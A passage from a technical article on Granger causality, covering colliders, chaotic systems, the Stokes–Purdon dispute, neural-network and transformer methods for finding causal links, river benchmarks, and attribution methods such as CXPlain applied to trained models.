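Y(t) = R_east(t−2) + v(t)

Nobody records the rain, and every random term has variance 1. With only the western stream (X) and the eastern stream (Y) in the data, X does not help predict Y, so the criterion correctly finds no effect. The analyst then adds the river gauge as a precaution. The river alone reduces the error variance for the eastern stream to 1.5, because half of the river's variation comes from the eastern rain. Adding the western stream reduces it to 1, because subtracting the western stream from the river gives the eastern rain exactly. The western stream now Granger-causes the eastern stream, with a log ratio of error variances of 0.41, although the western stream has no effect on the eastern one and the two share no cause.

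Statisticians call W a collider, because two influences meet in it. An analyst needs some idea of the causal structure to know which series to leave out, so recording as much as possible isn't enough to avoid colliders. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) proposes stricter versions of the test to reduce false links from colliders, common causes and indirect paths. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) deals with hidden causes by using the differences that interventions produce in the data, so its method requires somebody to have intervened.

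Extra series also weaken true links. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* derives a formula for this in linear systems with one lag:

Granger score = response × (1 − ρ²)

The response is the variance that X adds to the next value of Y, divided by the variance of Y's noise. The Granger score is the proportional increase in error variance when the forecast leaves out X, and ρ is the correlation between X and Y at the same moment. In the example with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, ρ is zero and both measures equal 0.16. With a correlation of 0.9, the score would be only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the response. With more series in the forecast, the share of X's variation that Y and the added series can together predict replaces the squared correlation, and this share never falls as more series are added.

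The paper applies this to brain scans of ten people at rest, divided into 80 regions. The Granger score was 39.4% below the response when the forecast included only the receiving region, and 73.0% below it when the forecast included all the others. The response comes from a linear model of the recordings, so these figures compare two ways of interpreting the same model and do not measure the effect of physically stimulating a region.

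If X affects Y only through W, adding W to the model removes the link from X to Y. Dufour and Taamouti (2008) recover such indirect influences by forecasting further ahead. X may add nothing to a forecast of Y one step ahead but still improve the forecast two steps ahead, because its influence takes two steps to reach Y through W.

### When the effect's past contains the cause

Granger knew that nothing can Granger-cause a perfectly predictable series. In his example Y grew in a straight line, which hardly matters in practice. The same problem affects chaotic systems, which follow exact rules but look random. Consider

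X(t) = 3.9X(t−1)(1 − X(t−1))

Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1)

X drives Y but does not Granger-cause it, because Y's own past is enough to predict Y exactly, so X's past can add nothing. Suppose that Y was 0.2 two steps ago and 0.3 one step ago. Then X must have been (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5 two steps ago. From that value, the rule for X gives 0.975 for one step ago, and the rule for Y then gives 0.54 for the current step.

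A linear test would probably find the link anyway, because a linear forecast from Y's past cannot capture the nonlinear rule for X. The link would then result from a weak restricted forecast, and a better forecasting method would remove it.

The calculation works because Y's history contains a record of X. In 1981 Floris Takens proved that this is typical of deterministic systems, where enough successive values of one variable usually identify the state of the whole system. In 2012 George Sugihara and colleagues used this idea to build a test called convergent cross mapping. It reverses Granger's procedure by estimating the cause from the history of the effect.

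Convergent cross mapping tests whether X drives Y by estimating X from Y's recent history. For a given moment, the analyst finds other moments at which Y had a similar short run of recent values, and estimates X as the average of its values at those moments, giving more weight to the closest matches. The analyst repeats this for many moments and calculates the correlation between the estimates and the real values of X. If X drives Y, the estimates should improve as the record gets longer, because closer matches become available. This improvement is the "convergence" in the method's name. A correlation that stays the same as the record gets longer does not count as evidence of a cause.

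In the chaotic example, cross mapping would wrongly suggest that Y also drives X. Y keeps only half of its previous value at each step, so its current value is 0.4X(t−1) + 0.2X(t−2) + 0.1X(t−3) and so on. A few recent values of X therefore determine Y almost completely, and cross mapping would succeed in both directions. The same error occurs whenever the driver controls the other variable so strongly that the two move in step.

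Randomness also limits cross mapping. In the original noisy example, Y(t) − 0.5Y(t−1) equals 0.4X(t−1) + e(t), and e(t) is much larger than the part due to X. No estimate of X from Y's history can have a correlation above about 0.37 with the true X, however long the record. Granger's test finds this link easily. A hidden common driver can also mislead cross mapping. For example, two animal populations that follow the same seasons may each contain a record of the seasons and so appear to contain a record of each other. The method therefore works best on long, clean records of systems that are mostly deterministic and only moderately coupled, and it does not remove the need to consider unrecorded variables.

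### The Stokes and Purdon dispute

Neuroscientists use Granger causality to study how activity in one part of the brain relates to later activity in another. Many use John Geweke's version, which divides the score among frequencies, because brain signals contain rhythms. In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) argued that statistical and conceptual problems make the method hard to apply and interpret in neuroscience.

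Their first simulation had three nodes with rhythms of 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. The first node drove the second, and the second drove the third. The usual procedure, which fits the full and restricted models separately, gave poor results. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017) reran the simulation in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* and confirmed this. With three lags, the correct number for the full model, the estimates were strongly biased. With 20 lags, they varied widely from run to run. Stokes, in the 2015 thesis *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, had also reported false peaks and even negative values, which make no sense for a measure of improvement.

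The problem comes from the restricted model, which leaves out one node. Even if three lags are enough to describe all the nodes together, the restricted model generally needs infinitely many lags for its forecast to be exact. A short model omits some of those lags, and a long one has too many coefficients to estimate well.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, answered that earlier work had already solved this problem. An analyst can fit only the full model and calculate the restricted forecast from it. When they repeated the simulation this way 10,000 times, with 500 observations each, the exaggerated bias and variability disappeared, as did the negative values. Faes and colleagues got similar results with the same approach. In a first reply from 2017, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon accepted the solution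 and regretted having missed some of the earlier papers. This objection, which was about estimation, is settled, though Stokes and Purdon noted that many analysts still fitted two models.

In the second simulation, Stokes and Purdon used a node with a rhythm of 50 cycles per second to drive another node, whose own rhythm they set to 10, 30 or 50. The receiving node behaved very differently in the three cases, but the Granger score at each frequency was the same in all three. This result is a conceptual objection to the measure, because even the exact score has this property and better estimation cannot change it.

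In the example with coefficients 0.5 and 0.4, suppose that Y keeps 0.9 of its previous value instead of 0.5. A one-time increase of 1 in X then adds a total of 4 to Y over time, instead of 0.8. But the forecaster already knows Y's past in both cases, so X's past still reduces the error variance from 1.16 to 1, and the log ratio stays at 0.148.

Stokes and Purdon argue that Granger causality is a poor guide to mechanism because it is independent of how the receiving region responds. A neuroscientist studying a rhythm wants to know what produces it, and that depends on the receiver's response. Barnett and colleagues replied that this independence was already known and that the measure was never meant to describe mechanism. They distinguish functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between recorded signals, from effective connectivity, the circuit that produces the signals. Granger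 causality measures the first, and methods that test specific models of the circuit address the second. Faes and colleagues also found the independence reasonable, and showed that an analyst can combine the measure with the receiver's power at each frequency to see how much of the receiver's rhythm comes from the transmitter.

In their reply, Stokes and Purdon granted that "information flow" and mechanism differ in the abstract, but doubted that researchers keep them apart in practice. They also argued that nobody can understand a score without seeing the fitted model behind it. Barnett and colleagues thought Stokes and Purdon misunderstood the model's role, which is only to calculate a dependence, not to represent the circuit. Both sides are right about the measure itself, but they disagree about whether neuroscientists can use it to answer the questions they are asking.

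### The defence from directed predictability

Barnett and Seth stated the underlying defence in 2016, describing Granger causality as "a" notion of causality rather than "the" notion, and as openly statistical rather than interventionist. They prefer to interpret it as a measure of information transfer because of its connection with transfer entropy. On this view, the first stream contains information about the second, so an analyst is right to report a link between them but would misread the result by expecting the sluice to raise the second stream.

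This answers the objections from hidden causes, receiving regions and controllers, because in each case the score correctly describes what helps to predict what. It only partly answers the objections from noise and slow measurement. The wall thermometer helps to predict the faulty readings, but it would not help to predict the weather if we had a good record of the weather. Even someone who cares only about prediction can therefore be wrong about the system if the instruments are poor or the measurements too infrequent. Barnett, Barrett and Seth list noise, sampling rates and averaging among the remaining challenges.

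The defence fits Granger's original aim less well, because a firm that asks whether advertising raises sales usually wants to know what would happen if it advertised more. The narrower interpretation is sound, but it makes the test less attractive.

Researchers often treat a change in a Granger causality score as a change in the underlying connection. Pelle and colleagues accept that Granger causality measures effects and not mechanisms, but they tested how far the score reflects such changes. In one simulation, they made the connection from a fast-rhythm region to a slow-rhythm region six times as strong. The score rose tenfold in one widely used program and about sixfold to sevenfold in another. When they instead strengthened the connection in the other direction, the score for the original, unchanged connection also rose. An increase in a score can therefore reflect a stronger connection,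 but in a circuit with feedback, the connection that strengthened may be the one in the opposite direction.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) ends with the statistician George Box's 1966 warning that people learn what interfering with a system does only by interfering with it. His warning is stricter than the theorems on direct effects require. But analysts of brain recordings rarely know that the conditions of those theorems hold, because most neurons go unrecorded and the instruments are often slower than the signals.

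## Neural networks trained to reveal Granger links in data

A linear regression can miss a nonlinear dependence completely, as in the coin example, so researchers began to make Granger's forecasts with neural networks. But a neural network mixes its inputs in hidden layers, so it has no separate coefficients on X's past to test. The analyst could train another network without X, but testing 100 series this way would take 100 more networks, one without each series, and networks trained separately differ by chance. Most methods therefore train only the full model and look for the links inside it.

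### One network for each series

Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, trained a separate network for each target series and added a penalty for every input series it uses. The network gᵢ for series i minimizes

Σₜ [xᵢ(t) − gᵢ(past of all series)]² + λ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

The group Wⱼ contains all the first-layer weights on the past values of series j, ‖Wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If every weight in Wⱼ is zero, nothing from series j enters the network, and the analyst concludes that j does not Granger-cause i.

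Suppose the series are hourly rain, wind and river level. The network that forecasts river level uses values from the previous hour and has two hidden units, so each input series has a group of two first-layer weights. Training alternates between a step that reduces the forecast error and a step that shortens every group by a fixed amount, here 0.1, and sets any group shorter than that to exactly zero.

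| Input series | Weights before shortening | Length | Weights after | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.54, 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Wind | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| River level | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.4 |

Rain and past river level improve the forecast, so the next error-reducing step moves their groups of weights further from zero again. Wind does not improve it, so its group stays at zero. The analyst therefore reports a link from rain to river level and none from wind. To find the remaining links, the analyst trains two more networks, one to forecast rain and one to forecast wind. A single shared network would not work, because a hidden unit that uses wind to forecast rain could also contribute to the river forecast.

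A series whose weights are all zero has no effect on the network's predictions, but a series with nonzero weights can also have no effect if later layers cancel it out. Tank and colleagues rely on the penalty to make this unlikely. The links found also depend on λ. In one simulation, λ = 0.01 produced some false links and λ = 0.037 recovered the right ones, but someone with real data would not know which value to trust.

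A second version of the penalty also identifies the lag. It counts the weights at longer lags several times, so they shrink to zero first unless the forecast depends on them. The analyst can then allow many lags without much harm.

Researchers often score such methods by ranking all possible links by strength and calculating the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Lorenz-96, a simulated climate model in which each variable responds to its neighbours, the networks of Tank and colleagues scored 0.957 with 500 time steps and 0.991 with 1,000. In a more chaotic setting they scored 0.865 and 0.920. A recurrent version, which needs no fixed number of lags, beat a penalized linear model and two other published methods on all five sets of simulated gene data.

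### Coefficients that change over time

First-layer weights can show that rabbits help to predict foxes, but they are not designed to show whether more rabbits mean more foxes or fewer. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks*, kept the form of a linear autoregression and let neural networks calculate its coefficients:

x(t) = Ψ₁(x(t−1)) x(t−1) + … + Ψ_K(x(t−K)) x(t−K) + error

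Each Ψ is a matrix with one coefficient for every pair of series, and a network recalculates it at each time step. The training loss adds two penalties to the squared error, one for large coefficients and one for coefficients that change quickly. If the second penalty is strong enough to stop all change, the model becomes an ordinary linear autoregression.

Suppose the typical coefficient of rabbits in the equation for foxes is +0.1 at lag 1 and +0.4 at lag 2. The analyst reports a positive link that is strongest after two steps. Marcinkevičs and Vogt take the median size of the coefficient at each lag and use the largest, here 0.4, as the strength of the link. To decide which strengths count as links, they train a second model on the same data in reverse time order, where true links should reverse direction, and choose the cutoff at which the two models agree best.

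In a simulation of predators and prey, the balanced accuracy for the signs of links was 0.93 for positive links and 0.999 for negative ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for a linear autoregression. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on present and absent links.

However, the sign of the coefficient does not always match the direction of the effect. If the coefficient on x is 3 − x, the contribution to the forecast is (3 − x)x. At x = 2 the coefficient is +1, but a small increase in x lowers the forecast. The penalty on fast-changing coefficients makes such cases less likely but does not rule them out.

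Marcinkevičs and Vogt also compared how well several methods detect links, whether positive or negative. On Lorenz-96 in its milder setting, the linear autoregression scored an AUROC of 0.940 and their own model 0.997. In the chaotic setting, the linear model fell to 0.745, while their model scored 0.970 and the component-wise network 0.979. On simulated brain scans with only 200 time points, the component-wise network (0.616) was no better than the linear model (0.615). Networks therefore helped most when the system was strongly nonlinear and the time series was long enough to reveal the nonlinearity.

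### Prediction alone and the role of input dropout

Both designs build the search for links into training. Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, ask whether a single network trained only to forecast all the series would learn the links anyway. They accept that the network's weights would not reveal the links, so they test whether series i Granger-causes series j by setting every past value of i to zero and checking whether the error in forecasting j increases.

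The network uses dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units. Sultan and Ombao leave dropout on during testing and repeatedly compare the error with and without series i, switching off the same units in both cases each time. One of their scores for a link is the share of repetitions in which the error is larger without i. This score measures how consistently the error increases, not by how much, so a tiny increase that occurs every time gets the maximum of 1.

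The networks were trained in three ways. The first used dropout only in the hidden layers. The second also made a forecast with randomly chosen input series removed and added its error to that of the full forecast. The third used only forecasts with series removed. On a simulated linear system and on Lorenz-96 with 20 variables, hidden dropout alone was enough to recover the links. On small nonlinear systems of three series, the AUROC was 0.88 for a chain of effects and 1.00 for a common cause and for a common effect. Each result comes from two to four runs.

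Input dropout matters when series overlap. Suppose that X drives Y with a weight of 0.4, that both X and the noise in Y have variance 1, and that the data contain X twice. A network trained to keep its weights small will give each copy a weight of 0.2. Setting one copy to zero then raises the error variance from 1 to 1.04, although a restricted forecast trained without that copy would be just as accurate as the full one. The comparison would therefore report a link from each copy, although there is none under Granger's definition. Input dropout removes some series during training, so a flexible network can learn to rely on the remaining copy. Neither of the larger simulations contained duplicated series, so their results do not show that input dropout is unnecessary.

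Sultan and Ombao also applied the method to brain recordings from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten without. It found links from frontal to temporal and central regions in the group without Alzheimer's but not in the group with it. Nobody knows the true links in these recordings, so the result is a difference between the forecasts for the two groups.

### Gradients in place of weights

A gradient measures how much a forecast changes when one input changes slightly. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes*, train one network for all the series and penalize its gradients. A link's strength is the average size of its gradient across lags, and the loss is the squared forecast error plus λ times the sum of all link strengths. The series can share a network because each input-output pair has its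 own gradient, even when pairs share hidden units.

Noise leaves small gradients between unrelated series, so the method includes a significance test. It scrambles the timing of the rhythms within each series, which preserves the strength of each rhythm but destroys the relations between series. It then retrains the network on many scrambled versions and keeps a link only if it is stronger than nearly all the links found in the scrambled data, after correcting for the number of links tested.

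Among eight neural methods, this one had the highest AUROC on the most chaotic version of Lorenz-96 (0.997) and on all five sets of simulated gene data (0.63 to 0.78). It also had the best balance of correct and false links on three industrial processes, but these results look weaker in absolute terms. On a chemical process with 31 variables, the published precision and recall correspond to 8 correct links out of 28, plus 15 false ones. Counting the 20 missed links, that is 35 errors, compared with 28 for a graph with no links.

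The method found 59 of 83 links in data from a food factory but also reported 89 false ones. It did much better on a distillation column with eight variables, where it found 17 of 20 links and reported three false ones. Liu and colleagues compared it only with other neural methods, so the experiments do not show whether analyzing these processes required a neural network.

### Do forecasting transformers recover causes?

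The strongest claim for prediction alone comes from Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*. They train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next values of all the series. They then use gradients to find which past values matter. Their theorem states that series j at lag ℓ is a direct cause of series i if and only if

average of [∂ log p(xᵢ(t) | past) / ∂xⱼ(t−ℓ)]² > 0

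Here p is the true probability distribution of the next value given the past. The theorem relies on conditions from the earlier theorems on direct effects: conditional exogeneity, no effects within a single time step and no exact cancellation. The network's input must also reach back far enough to include every direct cause. The result follows mainly from these assumptions. Because it concerns the true distribution, it would hold for any model that fits that distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and in many of their simulations a simple convolutional network did about as well as the deep transformer.

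Their experiments also use a narrower measure than the theorem, because they train with squared error, which fits only the average of the next value. For example, if Y(t) = X(t−1) × e(t), where e is noise with mean zero, then X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, which is always zero. The gradient of the forecast is therefore zero and misses the link, which the theorem's measure would detect.

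The simulations had 10 to 50 series and between 50,000 and a million time steps. Wang and colleagues compared the transformer with linear and nonlinear methods, including standard Granger tests, using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links reported. Overall, the transformer matched or beat the other methods, and its advantage was clearest with nonlinear effects, long lags and structures that changed over time. Simpler methods did well with less data when the system was linear. The transformer learned more false links as the number of hidden variables grew, but passing its graph to a method designed for hidden variables removed many of those links.

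On CausalTime, a benchmark with air-quality, traffic and medical data, Wang and colleagues had to reduce the transformer to a single layer and add a gradient penalty, so the model was no longer trained on prediction alone. The table gives AUROC scores, including those of Liu and colleagues on the same data.

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Granger test | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
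| Component-wise networks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Simplified transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Small two-layer network, read by gradients | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gradient penalty of Liu and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The small network beat the transformer on two of the three datasets, so the gains come more from the gradient method than from the transformer. Wang and colleagues also tried Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series, on three simple linear systems. Without further training, it forecast fairly well but recovered the links poorly. Training it on the new data improved both forecasting and link recovery.

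In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) tested another forecasting network after noticing that multiplying its input weights by its output weights seemed to reveal the Granger links. A linear model with the same narrow middle layer did as well or better on every simulated dataset. In the milder setting of Lorenz-96, the network scored an AUROC of 0.722, against 0.979 for a pairwise Granger test and 0.974 for a penalized linear regression.

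This shows that a network can look like a causal discovery method until someone compares it with a linear one. It does not refute Wang and colleagues, who read gradients and used far more data. Lade and colleagues also found that much of the apparent benefit of adding experimental data came simply from having more data.

### Rivers with a known direction

Most of these scores come from simulations, where the researchers wrote the equations or generated data to resemble real recordings. Real recordings rarely come with a reliable list of causes. Lade and colleagues show how much the list can affect a method's ranking, using six monthly climate indices. Their first list of true links included two between El Niño temperatures and an air-pressure index that measures the same phenomenon with the opposite sign. The Granger test ranked first of six methods when those two links were on the list and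 last when they were removed.

Rivers are a better test because water flows downstream. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected five years of river-flow measurements, taken every 15 minutes at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They worked out from maps and other records which station feeds which. The data include many of the problems discussed earlier, such as rain that reaches several stations at once and delays that shorten when the river is high.

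Stein and colleagues tested methods on thousands of small groups of stations. The table shows average AUROC scores for groups of three and five connected stations, and for groups of five from which they had removed a common upstream station.

| Method | Three stations | Five stations | Five, common source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger model | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Deep-network Granger method | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
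| Transformer pretrained on synthetic data | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Assume the smaller river feeds the larger | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The linear model was the most reliable of the established methods, and Stein and colleagues found no evidence that nonlinear methods were better. A rule based only on the size of each river scored close to both Granger methods. The scores also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use each method's best settings, which can't be identified without knowing the true causes. Pretrained networks improved greatly after further training on labelled rivers in Bavaria, and then beat the best earlier method on half of the sets of graphs. This further training requires data from a similar system whose causes are already known.

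Later tests on the same rivers gave similar results. In *SC3D* (2026), component-wise networks were much less accurate with 20 stations than with 10. In *AutoCause* (2026), the causal methods tested on the Bavarian rivers scored between 0.57 and 0.60, too close together to rank. Neural models have kept growing. *CausalMoE* (2026) describes a billion-scale model that did well in 22 of 28 simulated brain-scan settings. The river results are a reason to test such models on measured data before assuming that size helps.

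Linear methods may do well partly because many nonlinear effects are still monotonic. If more water upstream always means more water downstream, a straight line captures much of the relation even when the true relation is curved. In *Composable Causality* (2026), a linear method was nearly perfect on simulated data with nonlinear effects of this kind. On the same benchmark, however, about two-thirds of the links reported by the standard Granger test were false, probably because it reported indirect effects as direct ones.

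### From the network's inputs to the world

All these methods first establish that a network uses X to forecast Y. Concluding that X drives Y takes a further step, and it can fail in both directions, as an extension of the river example shows. Suppose that rain raises the river an hour later:

River(t) = 0.4 Rain(t−1) + e(t)

Rain and e are white noise with variance 1. The only records of the rain are readings from a poor rain gauge, which have an error of variance 1, and a camera's count of open umbrellas, which follows the rain with an error of variance 0.1. In the best linear forecast of the river, the umbrella count has a weight of 0.33 and the gauge reading has a weight of 0.03.

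A penalty on the weights makes this worse. If the analyst scales both inputs to variance 1 and adds λ times the size of each weight to the average squared error, any λ between about 0.16 and 0.76 removes the rain gauge and keeps the umbrellas. The network then uses a stand-in for rain instead of the rain record itself. Inspecting weights, computing gradients and removing inputs would all correctly show that the network relies on umbrellas, but they would not show that umbrellas affect the river, since banning them would not lower it.

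True rain is a hidden common cause here, which violates the transformer theorem's condition of exogeneity. A stand-in can also mislead when every series is recorded exactly. *One Thing Leads to Another* gives a system without noise, in which X follows the same chaotic rule as in the previous section and drives a second series:

Y(t) = Y(t−1) × [3.7 − 3.7Y(t−1) − 0.74X(t−1)]

Y has no effect on X, but Y's history again reveals X's past values, and the rule for X then gives its later ones. One network could therefore forecast X perfectly from X's past, and another could do so from Y's past. Y does not Granger-cause X, because X's past is already enough to predict X. Yet the second network would depend entirely on Y, so a network's use of an input does not even guarantee a Granger link.

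Networks can also miss real drivers whose effects are weak. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) reports that neural methods could not reliably tell real links from absent ones, even in small graphs with fairly large samples. The methods were more accurate when the real links showed up more strongly in the data. The theorems assume only that a real link leaves some dependence, however small, but a network trained on limited data can detect that dependence only if it is large enough to distinguish from noise.

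Wang and colleagues test their gradients with what they call an intervention. They change each input by one standard deviation, measure how the forecast changes, and find that the results closely match the gradients. This confirms that the gradients describe the network, but the test changes only the network's input, not the system that produced the data. In the river example, changing the recorded umbrella count would change the forecast, so the test would confirm the wrong link.

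Checking whether a link persists is a more relevant test. *GRACE* (2026) looks for links between 12 stations on the Elbe and keeps only those that appear in more than 70% of time windows, on the grounds that disturbances such as storms come and go. But a false link produced by a lasting hidden cause would also pass this filter. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* gives the example of consumer sentiment, which may affect the sales of two products in every region and so produce a false link that is as stable as a real one.

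A promotion in some regions could distinguish a real link between two products' sales from one due to sentiment. If the promotion changes how sales of one product affect sales of the other, a real link will change in those regions, while a link due to sentiment will stay the same. For linear systems, the paper proves that its method can identify the affected regions, even when they aren't known in advance, if the change is large enough and occurs in fewer than half of all regions.

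## Applying the criterion to a trained model

The networks in the previous section were used to study rivers, brains and factories, and hidden causes or poor records often made the results unreliable. Other researchers have applied Granger's comparison to the network itself. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, argue that the comparison is better justified there, because a computer program automatically satisfies the assumptions that nobody can check for an economy or a brain.

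### The argument for models

Schwab and Karlen apply Granger's definition to a trained model, treating its output as the effect. They take the definition to assume that the available information includes every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. Researchers generally can't verify these assumptions from observational data. But a trained model's output depends only on its inputs, provided the hardware and software are deterministic, and the model can't produce an output before it has the inputs. They conclude that the definition can measure how much each input causally contributed to the output.

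The assumption about relevant variables failed for the two streams because rain reached the second stream by a route that nobody had recorded. A program has no unrecorded route to its output. If a model calculates 2x₁ + 3x₂, its output can change only if x₁ or x₂ changes. The two inputs may be correlated because of a common cause, but it can affect the output only through their recorded values.

Applying the criterion to a trained model assumes that the model is deterministic. A chatbot that picks words at random can give different answers to the same question, and a recommender that remembers earlier visits can treat identical requests differently. The assumption still holds if the analyst counts the random numbers and the stored memory as inputs. This is possible because a program's owner can list everything the program reads, which an economist cannot do for an economy.

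The assumption that a cause comes before its effect needs a new meaning, because a classifier usually receives all its inputs at once, without timestamps. "Before" can refer only to the order of computation. This order determines the direction of influence, since overwriting an input can change the output but not the reverse. The equations of a structural causal model are one-way in the same sense. Ahmad (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, describes earlier work that treated a network's inner structure as such a model and used it to calculate each input's effect on the output.

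The order of computation can differ from the order of events. Suppose a hospital's model estimates whether patients had pneumonia on admission, and one of its inputs is whether they received antibiotics the next day. The antibiotics are an effect of the disease, but they are a cause of the model's estimate because the program computes the estimate from them. The order of computation also doesn't show how the inputs affect one another. Smoking damages the lungs, but deleting smoking from a patient's record doesn't change the recorded lung capacity.

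Both assumptions therefore hold for the model question. In fact they make Granger's test less necessary. Granger compared forecasts because economists can't rerun the economy with less advertising, but anyone who has a program can rerun it with a different input. *Causal interpretability and uncertainty estimation in mixture density networks* does this directly, by defining an input's attribution as

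E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

Here y is the model's output, and the first term is its average when someone sets input i to α. This is an interventional counterfactual for the program, and it involves no measure of error.

The argument in *CXPlain* has a gap at its last step. The definition concerns how well someone can predict the model's output, but the errors Schwab and Karlen compare are distances between that output and the true answer. The assumptions hold for the output, which depends only on the inputs, but not for the true answer, because whether a patient has pneumonia depends on much that the model never receives. If we applied Granger's definition literally to the output, the full prediction would have no error, since we could run the model, and the restricted prediction would be our best guess at the output without knowing one input. Schwab and Karlen instead measure how much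 worse the model becomes at predicting the true answer without that input.

### Attention trained to match error reductions

They first used this measure inside a network built for the purpose. A mixture of experts is a network made of smaller networks, called experts, whose results it combines using weights. In Schwab and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, each expert receives only one input or one group of inputs, and the output is

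ŷ = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ

Here cᵢ is the contribution of expert i, and aᵢ is its attention factor. The attention factors are positive and add up to 1. Separate small networks, called gates, calculate them from the internal states of all the experts.

It is tempting to treat the attention factors as measures of importance, but ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions and gives the factors no reason to have that meaning. Schwab and Karlen therefore trained a set of auxiliary predictors alongside the experts. One of these uses information from every expert. Each of the others goes without one expert. For every example, the leave-one-out contribution of expert i is

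Δᵢ = error without expert i − error with all experts

Dividing each contribution by the total gives target weights that add up to 1. The training loss combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty, weighted by α, for attention factors that differ from these targets. At α = 0, the network is an ordinary attentive mixture.

The auxiliary predictors closely resemble Granger's restricted forecast, because each learns to predict as well as it can without the missing information. However, a different part of the network produces the output, so an expert's attention factor can match its target and still be a poor measure of how much the expert adds to the output. Suppose two experts contribute 10 and 1 before weighting, with attention factors of 0.2 and 0.8. The first adds 2 to the output and the second adds 0.8, although the second has four times the attention. An input can also affect the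 output through the gates, by changing the attention that other experts receive.

### Prescriptions and cancer genes

Schwab and Karlen tested the mixture on monthly demand for prescription items in England in 2011 and 2012. They divided 585 features into six groups (past demand, online searches, weather, demographics, economic conditions and the labour market) and gave each group its own expert. The test set contained 1,891 medical practices whose data was not used in training.

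With the penalty set at α = 0.04, the targets accounted for 84% of the variation in the attention factors (r² = 0.84), compared with 19% without the penalty. This confirms that ordinary attention is a poor measure of how much each input reduces the error. The penalty trained the factors to match these targets, so the higher r² isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

The penalty also made the forecasts slightly worse. The table gives the average percentage error.

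| Model | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 32.79% |
| Ordinary feedforward network | 32.87% |
| Mixture of experts without the penalty | 33.08% |
| Mixture of experts with the penalty | 33.85% |
| Autoregressive model using past demand only | 34.98% |

The mixture without the penalty beat a model that used only past demand by 1.90 points (last row). Adding the penalty lost 0.77 points, about 40% of that improvement, though this is a small change relative to an error of 33%. Schwab and Karlen suggest that the two training goals pull the weights in conflicting directions. They found that an α of about 0.03 kept most of the accuracy and roughly 80% of the improvement in the attention factors.

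The main advantage was speed, because the network produces its attention factors along with each forecast. Explaining 17,316 series took 2 seconds of processor time. LIME, which fits a simple model to the target model's outputs on many altered copies of an input, took 10,464 seconds. SHAP, which uses altered copies to estimate Shapley values, took 729,068 seconds (more than eight days), even with only five copies per series.

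The gene study included 801 people, each with one of five cancers. Schwab and Karlen gave the network the activity of 100 genes, with one expert per gene, and trained it to identify the cancer. They then took the ten gene-cancer links that each method ranked most important and searched the medical literature for evidence of them.

| Method | Links with support in the literature, out of 10 |
|---|---|
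| Mixture of experts with the penalty | 10 |
| Random forest | 10 |
| SHAP | 8 |
| LIME | 8 |
| DeepLIFT, a gradient-like method for neural networks | 7 |
| Mixture of experts without the penalty | 2 |

Without the penalty, the mixture collapsed and put all its attention on a single gene for each cancer. Only five of its scores were above zero, so it had little chance of doing well on a list of ten. The penalty prevented this and here also cut the error rate from 4.86% to 2.16%, though an ordinary network's error rate was only 1.10%.

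The score of ten out of ten is less impressive than it sounds, because random forests, which combine many decision trees, did equally well with a standard importance measure not based on Granger causality. That measure, however, gives one set of scores for the whole dataset and can't explain a single patient's result. The published comparison also doesn't show how many of the other genes a similar search would have supported. Finally, evidence that a gene is linked to a cancer doesn't show that the network uses that gene. A network could ignore a well-known cancer gene and still classify every patient correctly by using others.

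### CXPlain and a worked example

*CXPlain* can explain a model that is already trained, such as a bank's credit model, without rebuilding it as a mixture of experts. It leaves the target model unchanged and trains a second model, the explainer, to predict the leave-one-out contributions.

The procedure needs a set of examples with known answers. For each example, the analyst runs the model with all its inputs and records the loss. The analyst then masks each input in turn, usually by replacing it with zero or its average, runs the model again and records the new loss. Choosing a fair replacement is difficult.

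| Input masked | Loss | Added loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | | |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

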